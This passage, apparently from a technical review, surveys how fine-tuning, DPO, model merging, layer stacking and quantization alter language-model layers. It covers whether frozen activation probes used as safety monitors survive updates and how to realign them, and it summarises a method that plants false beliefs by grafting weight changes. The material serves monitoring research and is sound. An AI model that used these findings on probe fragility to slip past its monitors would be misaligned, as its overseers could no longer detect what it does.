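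Sinha and colleagues looked for changes in encoding using crosscoders, which describe two checkpoints with one shared set of features and give each feature a direction in both. They found that most features survived every kind of training, but DPO rotated many of them and ORPO weakened many. These changes are consistent with the lower AUCs for both methods in Llama and Qwen. However, about 95% of the crosscoders' features never became active, so the crosscoders give only a rough picture of the models.

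The evidence above is about which layers contain a preference signal, not which ones use it. *Alignment is localized* describes a causal test on Llama 3.2 1B, using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Replacing the base model's activations with the instruction-tuned model's, one layer at a time, shifted the base model most towards the preferred answers in the middle layers. A simplified version of those activations, with only a few independent directions, worked almost as well. This suggests that the changes from tuning can be compact and fairly local, but the result comes from a single small model. The post also presents its findings as being about RLHF and DPO, but describes the tuned model as one trained on supervised examples.

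### RLHF and its stand-ins

Very little of this evidence concerns RLHF in the original sense, with a reward model fitted to human judgements. Sinha and colleagues' PPO runs come closest, but those runs tested general preferences, not refusal. Nguyen and colleagues used ORPO and excluded methods in which the model generates its own training text, because each model would have trained on different data. The later training stages of the Olmo 3 and OLMo 2 models were DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards, and Lu and colleagues used the same two methods.

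RLHF may well disturb a refusal direction as little as these methods do. It trains a model on its own text, which in Mukherjee and colleagues' experiments led to much smaller weight changes than training on unfamiliar text. But RLHF can also target refusal directly, as when a developer uses it to make a model refuse more or to stop it refusing harmless requests. That could disturb the direction more, whereas the updates in Lu and colleagues' models eroded refusal only as a side effect. None of these studies measured the direction or location of refusal before and after such training.

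## Do layers keep their roles when models are merged?

Layers probably keep their roles in the same order when the merged models descend from the same base. Whole layers from one fine-tuned model still work between layers from another, as long as they stay at the same depth. But few researchers have examined the internals of merged models, and most of the evidence comes from benchmark scores. The clearest measured change comes from duplicating layers during pretraining, which can make the roles repeat in a cycle instead of following a single sequence.

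### Four ways to combine weights

The simplest merge averages two models weight by weight:

θ_merged = (θ_A + θ_B) / 2.

Task arithmetic, from *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), works with differences from the base. A task vector is what fine-tuning added, τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base, and the merged model is

θ_merged = θ_base + λ_A τ_A + λ_B τ_B.

If λ_A and λ_B add up to 1, the base cancels out and the result is a weighted average of the two models. If both are 1, the merged model receives both changes in full. A negative λ subtracts a change, which can, for example, make a model produce less toxic text.

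Other merges keep whole layers intact. One can take some layers from model A and the rest from model B, or build a deeper model by stacking repeated layers. (People also speak of merging a LoRA addition into its own base, but that doesn't combine two models.)

The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the effects of task vectors may not add up when the vectors are added together. If two fine-tunes make the same change in different layers, the merged model can apply that change twice. Suppose a model multiplies its input by one weight in layer 10 and another in layer 20, and both weights are 1. One fine-tune doubles the output by raising the layer 10 weight to 2, and another does so by raising the layer 20 weight to 2. Adding both task vectors raises both weights to 2, which quadruples the output.

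### Why a shared base matters

A tiny network with two hidden units can subtract one positive number from another. One unit copies the first input and the other copies the second, so their input weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The output weights are (1, −1), so inputs of 5 and 2 give an output of 3.

Listing the two units in the opposite order gives input weights of (0, 1) and (1, 0) and output weights of (−1, 1). Given 5 and 2, the units now hold 2 and 5, and the output is still 3. The two networks give the same output for every input.

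Their average outputs 0 for every input, because its output weights are (0, 0). Both hidden units have input weights of (0.5, 0.5), so given 5 and 2, both hold 3.5, and the output is still 0.

Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) explain in *Git Re-Basin* that reordering a layer's units leaves the network's function unchanged if the next layer's weights are reordered to match. For a permutation matrix P, the layer's weights W₁ become PW₁ and the next layer's weights W₂ become W₂Pᵀ. A small network with three layers of 512 units has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ such orderings. Two models that start from different random weights will almost certainly end up with different orderings. Ainsworth and colleagues matched the units of two separately trained image classifiers before averaging their weights, and found no rise in loss along the straight line between the matched weights. On ImageNet, a harder set of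 images, some rise remained.

A transformer's MLP neurons and attention heads can be reordered in the same way. Fine-tunes of one base model usually still line up because they start from the same ordering and their weights don't change much. To swap the units in the example, training would have to move one unit's input weights from (1, 0) to (0, 1). If one fine-tune changes them to (1.2, 0) and another leaves them unchanged, the average is (1.1, 0), and the unit still responds to the same input.

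Averaging also preserves most of a property's strength when the direction that encodes it differs moderately between fine-tunes. If a matrix writes a property along directions 30 degrees apart in two fine-tunes, the averaged matrix writes it 15 degrees from each, at 97% of the original strength (cos 15°). If the directions were 90 degrees apart, 71% of the strength would remain (cos 45°).

Measurements of fine-tuned models fit this account. *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) found that the activations of a maths model and a coding model were most alike at similar relative depths. *RECALL* (2025) found that models fine-tuned on different tasks diverged in their late layers, as is usual, so those layers may be riskier to merge. The contrast between layers can be small, though. *QA-Merging* (2026) compared a model that reasons at length with one that reasons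 briefly. The average cosine distance between their activations was 0.046 in the eight layers where they differed most, which were mostly in the middle and late parts of the network, and 0.035 in the rest.

### When fine-tunes drift too far apart

Merging can fail even when the models share a base. In *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) tested 22 merges of models with common bases, and seven performed far worse than the base model. The maths and coding versions of Qwen2.5-7B scored 84.4% and 81.8% on GSM8K, but a plain merge of their task vectors scored 22.0%.

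To predict such failures, Lee and colleagues measure interference, the variance of the fine-tunes' changes at each weight. If two fine-tunes both raise a weight by 0.3, the average keeps the change and interference is 0. If one raises it by 0.3 and the other lowers it by the same amount, the changes cancel and interference is 0.09. Their score for a merge grows with the square root of interference and with how strongly the merge applies the averaged change. A threshold on this score flagged five of the seven failures and none of the 15 harmless merges. It then correctly predicted the outcomes of 12 of 14 further merges before anyone had evaluated them.

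Longer training makes a merge more likely to fail. The team continued pretraining one copy of a base model on Japanese web text and another on biomedical abstracts. At a fixed learning rate, the score grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens. Training longer at a higher learning rate improved each model in its own domain but pushed the pair past the threshold, and the average of the two models collapsed.

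Lee and colleagues repaired such merges by shrinking every averaged change and deleting the small ones. This restored the Qwen merge to 81.4% on GSM8K. On the harder MATH-500, the repaired merge scored 30.2%, compared with 53.6% for the maths model, so the repair also discards much of what that model had learned. These results come from weights and scores, so they don't show which layers stopped working in a failed merge.

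### A maths expert with another model's outer layers

Layer swapping depends more directly on layers having different roles. In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) wanted a model that could solve maths problems in languages with almost no maths training data. They fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.1 8B on English maths problems and other copies on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese.

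The language experts changed most in the attention weights of their first and last few layers. The first 16 of the maths experts' 32 layers hardly changed. Resetting a maths expert's first five and last two layers to their original values didn't reduce its gains, so the team replaced those layers with the language expert's. The best merges took the bottom three to five layers and up to two top layers from the language expert, and most of the rest from the maths expert.

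The table gives accuracy on MGSM, a translated set of school maths problems. The scores for the two merging methods are averages over nine pairs of experts, with each method at its best settings.

| Language | Original model | Language expert | Maths expert | Averaged weights | Layer swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8% | 24.7% | 29.5% | 29.3% | 32.8% |
| Telugu | 12.0% | 20.0% | 20.1% | 20.9% | 23.0% |
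| Bengali | 29.2% | 33.5% | 38.3% | 36.8% | 38.7% |
| Japanese | 33.6% | 35.9% | 42.7% | 38.7% | 40.1% |

Swapping beat averaging in all four languages, but it clearly beat the maths expert only in Swahili and Telugu, and did worse than it in Japanese. The Swahili merges also scored about two points lower in English than the maths experts. A single model trained on both the Swahili and maths data averaged 32.1%, close to the swapped models.

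The swap is a form of stitching without an adapter, and its success is good evidence that the two experts' layers still use compatible encodings. Bandarkar and colleagues also tried a buffer of averaged layers at each join, but it made no significant difference. They suspect that experts fine-tuned for longer would need one.

The evidence about roles is more indirect, because the team inferred them from the size of the weight changes, earlier research on language in the outer layers, and the final scores. Resetting the maths expert's outer layers shows that the model didn't need the updates to those layers, but it may still need the layers themselves.

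### Does it matter which layers one swaps?

Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, repeated the experiment with four models and three languages. Layer swapping averaged 21.5% on MGSM, compared with 20.4% for training on mixed data and 19.0% for the original models.

They also tested the choice of layers on English maths. After training every layer on maths, they reset some layers to their original weights.

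| Layers that kept their maths training | Accuracy in English |
|---|---|
| None | 78.4% |
| First eight and last four | 78.9% |
| All except the first eight and last four | 79.8% |
| All | 80.1% |

The middle layers preserved more of the gain, as expected, but the whole gain was only 1.7 points. The middle group also contains up to twice as many layers as the outer group, so its size may explain part of its advantage. Resetting equal numbers of layers at each depth would be a fairer test.

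Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, exchanged larger pieces between models that answer questions about images. They first located the roles of the layers in a base model. By swapping image information at different layers, they found that simple recognition depends mainly on the early third, while counting and reading text also need the middle third. Skipping layers in the late third harmed maths most. They then built hybrids from SFT checkpoints and the reinforcement learning (RL) checkpoints trained from them. The table gives scores on text-only maths for three publicly available training recipes.

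| Recipe | SFT model | RL model | SFT with RL's middle and late thirds | SFT with RL's early third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 78% | 78% | 81% | 73% |
| MMR1 | 60% | 62% | 61% | 79% |
| Revisual | 81% | 88% | 85% | 85% |

Li and colleagues conclude that RL mainly refines the middle and late layers, but their results give little support for placing its effect at a particular depth. Transplanting those layers helped under every recipe, but only by one to four points. In MMR1, the early third alone gave a gain of 19 points, and in Revisual it did as well as the other two thirds together. In a freezing experiment, RL raised one model's maths score from 26% to 34%, and the score still reached 34% with the late third frozen and 38% with the middle third frozen. The results do show that large blocks from the two checkpoints can work together, though Li and colleagues didn't check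 where the roles were in the hybrids.

### Looking inside a merged model

The most direct evidence comes from *Bring Reason to Vision* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). They merged LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with Dart-Math, a text-only maths model built on the same Llama base. They weighted LLaVA's task vector at 0.9 and Dart-Math's at 0.1. Accuracy rose from 25.4% to 28.9% on the mathematical part of MathVista, a visual reasoning test, but fell from 51.7% to 48.7% on its general questions.

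To locate these abilities, Chen and colleagues replaced the attention or MLP weights in one layer at a time. Restoring the original Llama weights in LLaVA hurt its performance on general questions most in the early layers, so its visual training seems to matter most there. Restoring LLaVA's weights in the merged model reduced maths accuracy from about layer 5 onwards, which suggests that those layers hold most of the maths skill added by merging.

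They also disabled each part by setting all its weights to the same small number, before and after merging. For general questions, the early and middle layers mattered most in both models. For maths, disabling almost any layer did more damage after the merge than before. Chen and colleagues conclude that merging brought reasoning into nearly all the layers.

The finding on general questions is good evidence that perception stayed in the same layers after merging. The maths finding is less convincing, because the merged model had more accuracy to lose. It also wrote much longer answers, reaching over 2.5 times the original length on tasks such as geometry. As with the ten-step maths solutions, the extra length alone could make damage to any layer cause a larger drop in accuracy.

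Other studies of merged models mostly concern encoding. Sigrist and Waldis (2025), in *A Pipeline to Assess Merging Methods via Behavior and Internals*, used five methods to merge the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B with its maths or coding version. They trained new probes on each merged model for more than 160 linguistic properties. Merging with the maths version often made word and sentence structure easier to decode than in either parent, even though benchmark scores were mostly between the parents' scores or below both. But the probes used only the last layer, so they can't show whether a property became decodable at a different depth.

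*SE-Merging* (2025) found that a merged vision transformer's activations on a given task were closest to those of the model fine-tuned for that task, especially in the deep layers. But *SurgeryV2* (2024) found that the activations of merged and fine-tuned models still differed at successive layers. Both results concern distances between activations, which rotation can change, so they don't show whether the layers do different work.

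### Moving a belief between checkpoints

Adding task vectors can also transfer a change from a base model to its post-trained version. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, used this to install beliefs. They trained a base model on invented documents, such as ones about companies that don't exist, and added the resulting weight change to the post-trained model. They compared this method, which they call grafting, with training the post-trained model on the documents directly.

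In Qwen3-14B, the grafted models gave the invented companies and other target entities a 98% probability of being real, compared with 95% after direct training. Grafting also distorted other beliefs less. After direct training on one set of documents, the model gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 53% chance of being real. The figure was 18% after grafting and 3% in the untouched model.

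Nutter and colleagues also fitted probes to separate true from false statements in the untouched post-trained model, then tested them on the grafted and directly trained models. On statements about which things exist, the probes' AUC was 84 out of 100 in the untouched Qwen model, 75 after grafting and 65 after direct training. In Llama 3.3 70B, the probes' performance barely changed under either method.

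A change learned in the base model can work in the post-trained model only if the two models' layers are still fairly compatible. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that base-model activations usually work in post-trained models. But these comparisons cover the whole network, so they don't show which layers carry the new belief or whether any layer's role changed.

The missing experiment would measure the same layer roles in a base model, its two fine-tunes and their merge. Researchers could ablate each layer in all four models on the same questions, allowing for differences in accuracy and answer length. They could also train new probes at every layer and patch activations from each parent model into the merge. Comparing merges that swap equal numbers of early, middle and late layers would show whether a layer's position matters as much as researchers assume when they swap layers.

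### Stacking and repeating layers

Depth up-scaling makes a pretrained model deeper and then continues its pretraining. To build SOLAR 10.7B, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) took two copies of the 32-layer Mistral 7B, removed the last eight layers from one and the first eight from the other, and stacked them. The resulting 48-layer model runs Mistral's layers 1 to 24 and then layers 9 to 32, so the middle 16 layers appear twice.

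Performance dropped at first but recovered quickly with continued pretraining. The finished base model averaged 66.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 61.0 for Mistral 7B, though the extra training may explain part of the gain. Kim and colleagues attribute the fast recovery to a smaller mismatch where the two copies join, because layer 24 feeds into layer 9, whereas stacking two complete copies would have made layer 32 feed into layer 1. They infer this explanation from benchmark scores, not from measurements of what the layers do.

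More recent models also duplicate mainly the middle layers. *JAI-1* (2025) describes a Thai-centred model that reached 64 layers by repeating only its middle blocks. A Korean-English model in *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) reached 48 layers by duplicating layers from the 7th to the 29th, and performed about as well as the original even before further training. Another approach, which *Optimal Transport Depth Up-Scaling* (2025) uses for comparison, inserts copied layers that initially add zero to the residual stream, so the deeper model starts out computing exactly what the original did. The same paper also notes that neurons can be in different orders in different layers, so averaging two layers to create a new one can cause the same problem as in the subtraction network.

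Some models even improve, without further training, when they run a few middle layers twice. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), repeating layers 18 to 22 raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) blends the results of repeated passes to keep the residual stream close to its normal state. These results are compatible with the collapse that Sun and colleagues saw when they replaced Llama 2's middle layers with copies of one layer, because repetition keeps all the original layers.

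Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, measured layer roles after duplication. They grew models during pretraining by repeatedly inserting a copy of a four-layer block in the middle and training further. They compared the resulting 24-layer models with an ordinary model of the same size, 1.7 billion parameters.

On a variable-tracking task, the ordinary model was close to its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Swapping neighbouring blocks of four layers also hurt the grown models' performance much less. Swapping blocks of eight in the middle reduced the ordinary model to chance, but not the grown models.

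Within each block, however, the layers had distinct roles. Attention contributed least in a block's first layer and most in its last. Skipping the second layer usually disrupted the third layer more than any other, and the third layer drew directly on the output of nearly all the layers before it. Reversing the order of four layers did more harm than swapping pairs of layers, especially when the reversal crossed the boundary between two blocks. Kapl and colleagues compare this pattern to that of a looped model, although the copies were free to diverge during training.

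Duplicating layers can therefore change the order in which a network works, so that the same short sequence of steps recurs through its middle layers. These models had copied layers from early in pretraining, whereas SOLAR's came from a finished model. Skipping and swapping layers in SOLAR before and after its continued pretraining would show whether the second copies of layers 9 to 24 repeat the first copies' work or take on new roles.

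## Can a probe trained on an earlier checkpoint read a later one?

A frozen probe usually keeps working after quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer resources to run. After fine-tuning, the results are mixed. In one large benchmark, LoRA fine-tuning lowered frozen probes' AUC by at least 0.05 in 43% of tests. In another study, probes for harmful requests worked about as well on later checkpoints as on the original. When a frozen probe fails, a newly trained one generally succeeds, so fine-tuning tends to change how a layer encodes a property without erasing it.

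### Twelve updates to two chat models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two small chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to detect four properties of a prompt. One set detected harmful requests, and another personal information. A third, the "refusal" probes, separated unsafe requests from harmless ones that sound unsafe. The fourth separated high-stakes from low-stakes situations in artificial prompts built from matched templates.

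The probes read the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at six layers from 4 to 24. For each combination of model, property and layer, Duan trained five probes on different random parts of the data, then froze them.

The models then went through twelve kinds of update. Five were forms of quantization, and three were LoRA fine-tunes on general instructions, safety, and rewriting text to remove personal information. Three more merged those LoRAs into the main weights. The last, QLoRA, trained a safety LoRA on a model already quantized to 4 bits. Some quantized versions existed only for Qwen, which left 2,520 tests.

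| Update | Tests | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The gap between quantization and fine-tuning holds at any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, not only at 0.05. Across that range, quantization caused a large drop in fewer than 7% of tests, while each kind of fine-tuning caused one in more than 35%. Merging the LoRA update into the weights made almost no difference, and nearly the same probes failed either way, so the damage comes from the change in weights, not from how the developer serves the model.

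Duan calls QLoRA the most damaging update, but the QLoRA runs used only safety data, while the LoRA figures average over three kinds of data, including a privacy fine-tune that hardly affected the harmfulness probes. Comparing QLoRA with the safety LoRA alone would be fairer.

### Privacy probes fail most

The property being probed mattered about as much as the update. The table pools all twelve updates and gives recall, the share of positive cases a probe catches, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

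| Property | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | Median change in recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal information | 0.85 | −0.089 | 57% | −7 points |
| Harmfulness | 0.95 | −0.024 | 36% | −10 points |
| High stakes | 0.98 | −0.014 | 21% | −12 points |
| Refusal | 0.99 | −0.005 | 8% | −3 points |

A third of these tests followed quantization, which accounted for only 16 of the 768 large drops, so the percentages understate the risk from fine-tuning. After fine-tuning alone, between 82% and 86% of the privacy tests must have shown a large drop, compared with 8–12% of the refusal tests.

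Part of the contrast comes from measuring the damage in AUC, which changes slowly near 1. For normally distributed scores, the median figures for privacy correspond to a loss of about 31% of the separation between the classes. The same proportional loss would have lowered the refusal probes' AUC from 0.993 to 0.953, which still wouldn't count as a large drop. The refusal probes lost only about 8% of their separation, so they were more stable on either measure, but counting large drops exaggerates the difference. The recall column also shows that a small fall in AUC can matter in practice, since the high-stakes probes lost 12 points of recall with a median AUC change of only −0.014.

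Duan suggests that personal information is a narrow property, encoded in low-variance directions that fine-tuning easily displaces. Some of the updates also trained the models specifically to handle text containing personal information differently. But safety training didn't disturb the refusal probes in the same way, so retraining a behaviour doesn't necessarily ruin a probe for the matching property.

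Refusal probes aren't always so stable. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) followed Duan's setup, using the same XSTest prompts, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and 7B on 256 or 512 refusal examples. Standard probes lost between 0.05 and 0.10 in AUC, averaged over the same six layers. Duan also used the 7B model, so the difference probably comes from the strength of the fine-tuning or another training detail.

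Bakker and Louizos also tried another kind of probe, which combines all six layers and then describes each activation by its angles to the activations of a fixed set of "anchor" prompts. These probes lost 0.03 to 0.04 in the 3B model and at most 0.012 in the 7B model.

Combining layers seems to matter more than using anchors. In the 7B model, anchored probes that read one layer at a time did no better than standard probes. Rotating every activation together leaves the angles between them unchanged, but anchored probes can benefit from this only if the anchor prompts are run through the updated model, and the best results came from keeping the original model's anchor activations. A standard probe on all six layers would be a useful comparison.

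### No safe depth

Quantization did little harm to probes at any of the six layers Duan tested. The LoRA updates degraded probes in most of those layers, and QLoRA did the most damage in the middle layers.

This doesn't match the usual pattern of fine-tuning, in which activations change most near the output. The mismatch is possible because a large change in a late layer can be mostly perpendicular to the probe's weight vector, while a small change in a middle layer can lie along it. Choosing an earlier layer for a monitor because early layers change less therefore gives little protection.

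### The signal moved

Duan trained new probes on the updated models in 42 of the cases to test whether fine-tuning had erased the properties. These new probes recovered a median of 98% of the AUC that the frozen probes had lost. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) also found that the classes remained separable after updates, although the frozen thresholds no longer gave the intended false-positive rate.

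Two other checks make it less likely that the drops were an accident of the setup. Repeating the safety fine-tune with three random seeds changed the median drop by at most 0.024. The drop was larger for probes that read the model's response (0.082) than for those that read the prompt (0.030), so the problem isn't limited to the last token of the prompt.

Retraining a probe doesn't always recover as much accuracy. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed an Olmo 3 7B model through reinforcement learning on code, using probes to predict which task the prompt had assigned to each entity. Accuracy fell from 86% to 71% with a probe trained on the base model and then frozen, and to 79% with a probe retrained at each checkpoint, so retraining recovered only about half of the loss. The model also got worse at recalling the assigned tasks, which suggests that its activations may have carried less readable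 information about them.

### Predicting which probes will fail

Testing every probe after every update takes time, so Duan tried to predict the drops beforehand, using nothing from the updated model. The predictors used the type of update, the property, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and measurements of the original activations, such as the distance between the two classes.

The baselines were simple lookup tables, such as the average drop for each combination of update and layer. On tests from a family of updates the predictors had never seen, their rank correlation with the actual drops was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table. For a new property, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.62.

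For a new model they were 0.67 and 0.64, too small a gain to meet the standard Duan had set in advance. This is the weakest part of the evidence, because with only two models the predictors had to learn from one and predict the other. It is also the part that a developer with a different model would rely on. The predictions are still useful for deciding which probes to check first. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, ranking them by predicted risk caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did.

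### Repair without labels

If an update has moved a property to a new direction, we can map the new activations back instead of retraining the probe. Running the same unlabelled prompts through both checkpoints gives pairs of old and new activations, x and x′. We then fit a matrix A that makes Ax′ as close as possible to x, for example by minimising the sum of ‖Ax′ − x‖² over all the prompts. The frozen probe scores Ax′ instead of x′.

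In the customer-service example, training rotated the activations by 30 degrees, so A would rotate them back. The activations for angry messages would again lie where they did when the probe was trained, and finding A would not require anyone to label messages as angry or calm.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cases, fitting one map for each combination of model, update and layer. The probe had degraded enough to need repair in 111 cases, and realignment repaired it in all of them.

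| Property | Cases repaired, out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Personal information | 51 |
| Harmfulness | 27 |
| High stakes | 24 |
| Refusal | 9 |

A repair counted as successful if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought AUC back above 0.70, which is a fairly low standard. Repairs for the two most fragile properties did much better than that. The privacy probes returned to an AUC of 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and the harmfulness probes to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs of activations made the probes much worse.

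This also supports the view that the signal had moved, because the map takes only the new activations as input and couldn't have restored information they no longer contained. The method requires the old checkpoint or its saved activations on the alignment prompts, so a developer who deletes both has to use labelled examples again.

### Eight successors of four base models

Tsatsos found much less damage. The study trained probes on four base models to separate safe from unsafe XSTest prompts, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model: a reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and the developer's instruction-tuned chat model.

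XSTest uses the same alarming words in its safe and unsafe prompts, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". Tsatsos always tested a probe on types of prompt that weren't in its training data. The table gives the change in the frozen probe's AUC and the angle between the safe-to-unsafe directions in the base model and its successor.

| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled model | Instruction-tuned model |
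|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | −0.003 (35°) | −0.006 (34°) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | −0.011 (35°) | +0.017 (24°) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | +0.003 (31°) | +0.027 (17°) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | +0.010 (31°) | +0.006 (17°) |

The changes were also small on OR-Bench, a separate set of toxic prompts and harmless prompts that sound harmful, ranging from −0.015 to +0.053. The angle poorly predicted whether a probe would lose accuracy.

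The rotation doesn't seem specific to harm. Tsatsos built 38 other directions the same way from unrelated labels, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by similar amounts. Distillation apparently moves much of the activation space, and the direction for harm moves with it.

Earlier work found that probes trained on a base model can still work after instruction tuning. *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models* (2025) trained probes to predict a base model's answers to questions about people and other entities. Applied to the instruction-tuned version, the probes could often predict the answers it gave when a prompt got around its refusals. Instruction tuning had made the model refuse to answer ordinary prompts but had left much of its encoding of the answers in place.

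### Why 35 degrees costs so little

The distilled Llama model had the largest rotation, 35 degrees, and its figures help explain why the losses were small. If the classes form round clouds, the frozen probe keeps 82% of the separation between them after this rotation, which would lower an AUC of 0.908 to 0.861. The drop is modest for such a large angle partly because AUC changes slowly when the classes are already far apart.

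The classes were also easier to separate in the distilled model than in the base model, and a new probe trained on the distilled model reached an AUC of 0.930. Keeping 82% of that larger separation gives an AUC of 0.886. The classes were easier to separate in all eight successors than in their base models, by 0.003 to 0.052 in AUC, which explains how a frozen probe can do better on a successor than on the model it was trained on.

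The measured AUC was higher still, at 0.897, probably because some of the rotation was perpendicular to the probe's weight vector, where it can't affect the score. Across the four distilled models, the frozen probes kept 88–98% of the separation that fresh probes found, compared with the 82–86% predicted from the angles. This explanation is uncertain because it is based on four models, and the instruction-tuned ones showed no consistent difference. The prediction also assumes round clouds, and a rotation can do far more damage when the clouds are stretched, as in the customer-service example.

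### Harm or the appearance of harm

A probe might transfer well because it detects something simpler than harm, such as alarming vocabulary, that every checkpoint encodes. Tsatsos tested this by comparing the probes with classifiers given only the text. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier had an AUC of 0.728, well below the 0.878–0.931 of the base models' probes, so the probes were using more than the words.

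The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, where the classifier's AUC was 0.640 and the probes' ranged from 0.669 in Llama to 0.840 in the largest Qwen. The probes flagged almost no ordinary instructions, but they flagged 29–42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful, so they evidently respond partly to how dangerous a request sounds. A frozen probe can therefore keep its accuracy across checkpoints and still be poor at detecting actual harm.

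### Why the two studies disagree

Duan and Tsatsos both froze linear probes and applied them to later versions of the same model, but their studies otherwise had little in common.

| | Duan | Tsatsos |
|---|---|---|
| Starting models | Two chat models | Four base models |
| Properties | Four | Unsafe or safe request |
| Later checkpoints | Quantized or fine-tuned with LoRA | Distilled or instruction-tuned |
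| Tokens read | Last token, in chat format | Average of last eight tokens, raw text |
| Layers | Six fixed layers | Best layer for the base model |
| Main result | Share of tests with a large drop | Average change in AUC |

The choice of property explains much of the difference between Duan's and Tsatsos's results. Duan's refusal probes used the same XSTest prompts as Tsatsos's harm probes, and their median change in AUC was also tiny, at −0.005. Most of the large drops came from other properties, above all personal information. This explanation is the best supported because Duan varied the property while keeping the updates the same, but it is incomplete because Bakker and Louizos found larger losses on XSTest too.

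Averaging also hides some failures. With the layer fixed in advance, Tsatsos's probe for Llama after distillation lost 0.125 on prompts about historical events and 0.062 on prompts about privacy. Duan would have counted both drops as large. But the difference in counting can't explain the whole gap between their results, since Duan's median change after LoRA was −0.037, while Tsatsos's worst average change with these fixed layers was −0.019.

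Layer choice probably matters less. Tsatsos picked the layer where the base model separated the classes best, which might be unusually robust. But when Tsatsos tried a simpler probe at every layer of every model, the largest loss was 0.030.

Which tokens the probe reads may matter more. A model starts forming its reply at the last token of a chat-formatted prompt, and Laubrock found that SFT changed activations more there than at the tokens of the text being judged. Duan read only that last token. Tsatsos averaged over eight tokens and left out the chat format, which might also have hidden some of the change in the instruction-tuned models. Nobody has compared the two positions using the same probes and updates.

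The amount of training does not explain the difference well. DeepSeek distilled its models on about 800,000 examples, far more training than a small LoRA run usually involves, yet the probes lost less performance after distillation than after LoRA fine-tuning.

Reinforcement learning gives similarly uneven results. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos found that three or four models trained from these bases by reinforcement learning alone had hardly changed, and the probes' AUC moved by at most 0.002. But Ravulapalli and Chadha, who probed for a different property, measured a 15-point loss during training on code.

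Probes can probably transfer between checkpoints only because the checkpoints share ancestry. When Bakker and Louizos moved standard probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which have the same width and depth but were pretrained separately, the probes did no better than chance on trivia questions.

### Probes on a model still in training

Frozen probes can fail much faster while a model is still learning its basic task. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, trained small transformers on synthetic stories that varied in a few slots, such as the character's name and the place. In all three runs, probes matched to one checkpoint fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. Probes moved between models with different random seeds performed at chance from the start.

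The new activations still contained the information the probe needed. Dingeto used about 7,000 unlabelled pairs of activations to fit an affine map, which multiplies the new activations by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The map restored the probe's original performance in all nine cases tested, including later checkpoints and models with other seeds.

Dingeto also restricted the map to see what kind of change had occurred. A pure rotation recovered only about half of the loss. Recovering nearly all of it required a map that also stretched or skewed the space, in 16 to 64 independent directions. Maps limited to one or four directions recovered almost nothing. Measuring an angle between two checkpoints can therefore miss much of the change that affects a frozen probe.

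These models had eight layers and 256 dimensions and were trained on templated stories, so the 1,500-step figure won't carry over to a large model. The speed of the change also depends on the learning rate and on how early in training one starts. The result is most relevant to developers monitoring a model during training, when each checkpoint may need its own realignment.

Realignment can't help if training removes the information. Dingeto deliberately caused this by training a model to move its activations closer to an imperfect reconstruction of them. Newly trained probes then failed too, although the model predicted text as well as before.

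Dingeto's remedy is to train the model to keep chosen information readable by adding small linear classifiers to the training objective. In Pythia-160M, newly trained probes for 64 chosen words then reached an AUC of 0.97–0.99, compared with 0.77–0.80 without the classifiers, while prediction loss rose slightly. But the effect began to weaken within 250 steps of later fine-tuning, and it didn't extend to words outside the chosen set.

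### Reusing a whole dictionary of features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and hope that each one represents a recognisable concept, such as Python programming. The encoder gives every feature a score and sets most scores to zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its score and adds the results to reconstruct the activation.

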